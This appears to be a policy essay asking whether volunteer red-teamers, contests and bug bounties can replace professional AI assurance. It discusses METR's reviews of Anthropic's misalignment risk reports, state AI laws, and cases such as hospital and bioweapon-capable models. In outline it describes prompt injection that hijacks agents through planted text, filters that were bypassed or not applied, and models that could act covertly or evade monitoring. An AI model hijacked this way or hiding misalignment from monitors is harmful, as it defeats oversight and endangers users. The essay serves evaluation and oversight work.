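The bank that wants to buy a shop's customer-service agent needs a stated standard, such as no more than one leaked record in 100,000 conversations, because nobody can check a claim that the agent is "safe". The scope should specify the version of the agent, the tools it can use and the languages the bank's customers speak. The evaluator should be independent, with nothing to gain from a good result, and needs access to whatever could prove the claim wrong, which may include filters and logs as well as the chat window. A second evaluator using the same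 method should get about the same answer. A named person or firm must also answer for the statement, and lose money, a licence or at least a reputation if it is wrong.

| Requirement | Volunteers | Contests | Bug bounties | Professional evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Rarely | Rules for a win, seldom a safety threshold | Rules for a valid flaw | Possible, but unsettled for some risks |
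| Defined scope | Each person chooses | Fixed scenarios | Published list | Agreed with the developer |
| Access | Public products and open weights | Whatever the organiser supplies | Mostly public products | From one document to almost everything |
| Independence | Strong | Strong for entrants, weaker for organisers whom developers fund | Reporters are independent, but the developer judges | Weaker if the developer pays or chooses |
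| Repeatable method | Rarely | Attacks can be rerun, but the crowd changes | Single findings only | Usually, if published |
| Answerable party | Nobody | The organiser, for running it fairly | The developer, about its own product | A named firm, often with only its reputation at stake |

Better rules could fix some of these weaknesses. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers gave contributors numerical claims to test, which is close to a stated standard. It is harder to make someone answerable for the evaluation as a whole. Entrants vouch only for their own attacks, and no rule can make several hundred strangers jointly responsible for what they failed to find. An organiser could accept that responsibility, but would then be acting as a professional assurer and using a crowd to do the testing.

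### The argument for replacement

The argument that outsiders could do the whole job has four premises:

1. Failures that matter show in behaviour that outsiders can provoke.
2. Enough varied outsiders will provoke them.
3. Someone judges the findings correctly, and the developer fixes them.
4. If a lot of effort then finds little, other people may rely on the system.

Few people publicly defend all four, but companies rely on something similar when they advertise how much testing a product has gone through. Gillespie and colleagues note that developers often promote new products as red-teamed, and that some critics call the practice "security theater".

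### Can outsiders provoke the failures that matter?

A fault inside a model can only hurt someone through what the model writes or does. Testing behaviour therefore checks for harm directly, and it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. This argument is convincing for an email assistant that strangers might hijack, because an outsider can plant malicious text in an email and see how the assistant responds.

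Outsiders can test only the system they are given. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In May 2025, Anthropic was also paying invited testers to attack filters of this kind, but they could not have discovered that contractors' conversations bypassed the filters. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

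Some of the most serious risks may also arise before the public uses a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that some forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through the company's own internal use. If Anthropic is right, a contest on the released product tests the less dangerous setting for these risks.

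Letting volunteers test companies' internal systems would help, but no company would give such access to anonymous strangers. It would check their backgrounds, bind them to secrecy and supervise their work, so they would in effect become unpaid professional evaluators. Volunteers can therefore replace professionals in finding many failures in ordinary products, but not in finding gaps in internal controls or the hidden or slow harms that public testing cannot detect.

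### Will enough people provoke them?

The best evidence that volunteers can replace professional assurance comes from the contests. Entrants broke every model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025. Crowds also include people no firm would have thought to hire, such as the Melbourne lawyer who ranked first on Gray Swan's original platform.

A crowd can miss a flaw that a few experts find, as happened with one version of the filters in Anthropic's bounty. Nobody knew beforehand how many participants would have been enough to find it, and nobody knows this for any other crowd that finds nothing.

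AI tools could let each volunteer search much more widely, but they could also make the crowd less varied. If 100 people each have an independent 3 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 95 percent. If they all run the same automated attacker instead, and it either finds the flaw for everyone or for no one, the chance is still 3 percent, the same as for one person. Organisers who want variety would have to pay for different methods as well as for more people.

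### Are the findings judged correctly and fixed?

This premise is quite strong for some findings. For example, an ordinary program can confirm that a hijacked agent sent a file to a stranger, and the developer can train the model on the attack and then rerun the attack.

The premise is weaker when people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, or when the developer keeps its repairs secret. Losses at each stage also add up. If judges accept 80 percent of the real flaws that contributors report, and the developer fixes 80 percent of those, more than a third of the reported flaws remain unfixed. Developers could publish what they fixed and invite the finder to try again, which would take little effort, but contributors cannot make them do it.

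Neither volunteers nor professional evaluators can compel a developer to act, but professionals can have more influence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that models could automate AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. A contest entrant who wins $200 for an attack has no comparable way to follow up on it.

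### Does finding little justify relying on the system?

Cryptography offers the best precedent. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST chose the cipher that became the Advanced Encryption Standard after a public competition in which cryptographers spent years attacking each other's designs. People trust a cipher largely because many skilled attackers have failed to break it, even though most of those attackers never signed a formal assurance that it was secure. That trust can be misplaced, but it is a reasonable basis for a decision.

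The comparison between ciphers and AI is limited. A cipher's design is public and stays the same for decades, and cryptographers mostly agree on what counts as breaking it. AI developers replace their models every few months and keep many details secret, and CAISI calls AI security evaluation a "continuously moving target". Even in the cipher contest, a public agency chose the winner and endorsed it as the standard.

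The argument for replacement fails here, even if the other three premises are true. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant because a large contest found almost no problems with it, and the assistant then harms a patient. The entrants promised only to try to find problems, and the organiser promised a fair contest. The developer reported the result accurately and said nothing about hospitals. They all kept their word, but none of them had stated that the assistant was fit for hospital use.

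The developer could cite the contest results as assurance, but it would be vouching for its own product. An insurer could instead price its cover according to the results. This might work well, but the insurer would need to set a standard, examine the evidence and pay for its mistakes. That is a professional's job, so volunteer testing would still need a professional to provide the assurance.

Not every use needs professional assurance. Someone choosing a chatbot for recipe ideas can reasonably rely on its public record, because a bad answer would only spoil a dinner.

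### What METR could see, and what it concluded

Professionals should face the same questions, and METR's October 2026 review is a good test because it concerned the kind of claim volunteers cannot check. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Its argument rested on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. A public contest could have tested very little of the evidence, which covered how Anthropic trained the models, how it monitored them inside the company, and an unreleased model it had no plans to ship.

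In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, where they could read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter METR's conclusions.

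METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but it based this view mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and the withheld examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

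How much a reader should trust an assessment's verdict depends on the method behind it. Suppose an assessment would conclude "low risk" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 70 percent of the time when it is high. A reader who starts at even odds should raise the probability of low risk only to 56 percent after seeing that verdict. The verdict may be correct, but the assessment provides little reason to believe it. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also has to be reconsidered whenever a more capable model arrives.

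Under the six requirements, METR's review was closer to a careful second opinion than to assurance. It had a defined scope and named authors. But "low" is a vague standard, METR had access to only one document, and readers without that document cannot repeat the review. METR also agreed with the rating without vouching for the method behind it. Because METR said this plainly, its review is probably more useful to the public than a certificate would have been.

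### The same questions for professionals

On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six people at METR received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic kept no veto over publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

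More access let METR examine more, but not necessarily show more to others. Its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

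That is a fair reason, but the lightweight October review was published without redactions, while readers have to take much of the deeper assessment on trust. METR partly made up for this by describing which important evidence it could not discuss.

Others doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges's most practical objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks,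 but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

METR's record does not clearly show whether it is independent of Anthropic. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be less likely to do. But it also agreed with the overall rating in both October and November, as one would expect of an honest evaluator that thought the risk was low, or of one that was careful not to lose its access. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right while they lack much of the evidence.

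In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. If so, professionals also lack the first requirement of assurance, and hiring more of them would not supply it. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.

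Professionals therefore fail some of the same tests as volunteers. But they are more useful for assurance because they can see things that volunteers never will, and because there is someone to ask for an explanation when they are wrong.

### What the law asks

| Rule | What it asks about outsiders | Would a contest or bounty satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year, from 2028 | No |
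| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role, but no audit | There is no outside test to satisfy, though a company could disclose one |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The same |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation by qualified independent outsiders, with exceptions | Probably not, though a bounty helps with monitoring after release |

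Illinois has gone furthest. Its law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). These larger developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

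An attack contest would not meet this duty, because it tests a model and the audit examines a company. Hijacking an agent does not show whether the developer reported an incident on time. But even a clean Illinois audit will not show that a model is safe. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework, which must cover subjects such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed a mediocre framework perfectly.

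The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The three state laws are otherwise very similar, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers have to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that covers the extent of any third-party evaluators' involvement. The word "any" apparently allows a company to report that there was none. A company that ran a contest could mention it in this report, though it is unclear whether lawmakers would regard entrants as evaluators.

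Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. Exceptions include cases where the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or where the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. An open crowd would not meet these requirements, though a private bounty that admitted only vetted specialists would come closer. The code also lists bug bounties and community evaluations among the ways to monitor a model after release, which seems a sensible place for them.

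American companies have also made promises that go beyond these laws, though these depend on the companies' willingness to keep them. Anthropic says that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads patients' records and drafts discharge summaries. A reasonable standard might be that no more than one summary in 10,000 leaves out a recorded drug allergy. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require checking about 30,000 summaries and finding no omissions. Checking them by hand would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each, though a program could do some of the work.

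Volunteers cannot do this test, because the hospital is not allowed to give its patients' records to strangers. Invented records would avoid that problem, but they would lack the abbreviations, gaps and contradictions that cause many of the errors. The hospital's own clinicians, or evaluators under contract, would have to check real cases.

A crowd could still test for an attack that the clinicians probably would not look for. The assistant will read letters from outside the hospital, and an attacker could hide instructions in one. Contest entrants could try this on a copy of the assistant with fictitious patients, and the vendor could fix what they found before the hospital switched the assistant on. Someone at the vendor or the hospital would then have to take responsibility for the whole assistant, including the risks that the contest did not cover.

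### A model with dangerous biological knowledge

Volunteers most clearly cannot replace professionals when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Invitation-only bounties test whether a determined person can get past the model's filters, but not how dangerous the knowledge behind those filters is. Establishing that takes specialists who can judge the model's answers safely.

They also don't show whether every conversation passes through the filters. Professional evaluators who tested only the public product would have missed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic, as the bounty hunters did. To find it, they would have needed a list of every route to the model and records of which safeguards ran on each, and expertise in biology would not have helped. For this kind of risk, assurance depends as much on routine checks of company systems as on skilled attacks.

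### A small developer with no audit budget

Volunteers come closest to replacing professionals when a small company releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Gillespie and colleagues note that smaller companies may be unable to afford their own adequate red teams and may turn to specialist firms. A company that cannot afford those either may have only the public to test its model. The Illinois audit would not apply to such a company, because its revenue would be below the threshold.

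An open model has advantages for outside testers. Everyone can get the same file, which never changes, so the scope is clear and anyone can repeat a test. Testers don't need the developer's permission and can examine the model's internal workings. If the developer publishes numerical claims, volunteers can test the model against them, as they did at DEF CON in 2024.

Volunteer testing again lacks someone to answer for the result. In practice, that responsibility may fall to whoever builds a product on the model, since the developer could be a handful of people with no money to lose. If volunteers discover a month after release that the model gives dangerous help, they can warn people, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a high refusal rate proves little about what modified copies might do.

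A small developer whose model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities can reasonably release it with a record of public tests and describe it as tested rather than assured. If the model might be dangerous, a small budget is a reason to delay the release until a public institute or another funder can pay for a proper evaluation.

### Crowds for discovery, professionals for sign-off

The most obvious mixed arrangement is for the crowd to search for problems and a professional to judge how much the search shows, which is roughly how NIST chose its cipher. The professional would write the standard and the scope before the contest, check a sample of the judges' decisions, and retest the repairs. They would also examine whatever the crowd could not reach, and then sign a statement in their own name.

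Parts of this arrangement already exist in the British and American institutes' work on Gray Swan's contests. CAISI has also evaluated DeepSeek's models itself and found them easier to hijack than leading American ones. But the institutes do not take the last step of certifying the contest models as fit for any use.

The main danger is that professionals rely too much on volunteers. A large contest in which few participants succeed looks impressive, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to treat it as stronger evidence than it is. The firm's signed statement should therefore specify which conclusions rest on the contest and which rest on other work.

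### Paid standing panels

A developer or an institute could instead keep a panel of outside testers on retainer. About 50 entrants did most of the attacking in the late 2025 Arena, so a panel of that size could do most of the same work. At 100 hours a year each and $139 an hour, roughly what the seven experts in *Render Before Reading* cost, the panel would cost about $695,000 a year. That is more than 17 times the Arena's prize fund for one round, but a retainer would pay testers even for searches that find nothing, which prizes discourage.

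A panel would also make results easier to compare, because similar people would attack each new version under the same rules. Its members could sign confidentiality agreements and test unreleased models. OpenAI's network of vetted outsiders already works somewhat like this, although OpenAI chooses the members.

Over time, however, the panel's members would probably run short of new ideas and come to depend on the income. Replacing a third of them every year would help with both problems, and open contests could supply the recruits. The panel would still need a professional to turn its findings into a statement that others can rely on.

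### Public funding

Public funding could let developers pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Developers would pay a fee, and a public body would select the testers and decide what they examine. Illinois's new law already requires large developers to pay fees, though the bill's summary does not say that any of the money will go to testing. If the public body also had a legal right of access, the arrangement would answer Gyges's objection that a company can send its evaluators away.

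The money would then depend on politics. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models that posed serious risks to share their red-teaming results with the government. Gillespie and colleagues note that the order was later rescinded. A fee written into law would be harder to cancel than an order, but a legislature could still repeal it. A government may also have its own reasons for keeping results secret.

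Public funders could also provide the openness that Cotra wants by requiring evaluators to publish their evidence wherever it is safe. Volunteers could then repeat an evaluator's analysis or attack the system it had approved, as they already do with companies' own claims. They could not check what remained redacted, but they are well suited to testing confident claims, because a single reproducible failure is enough to disprove one.
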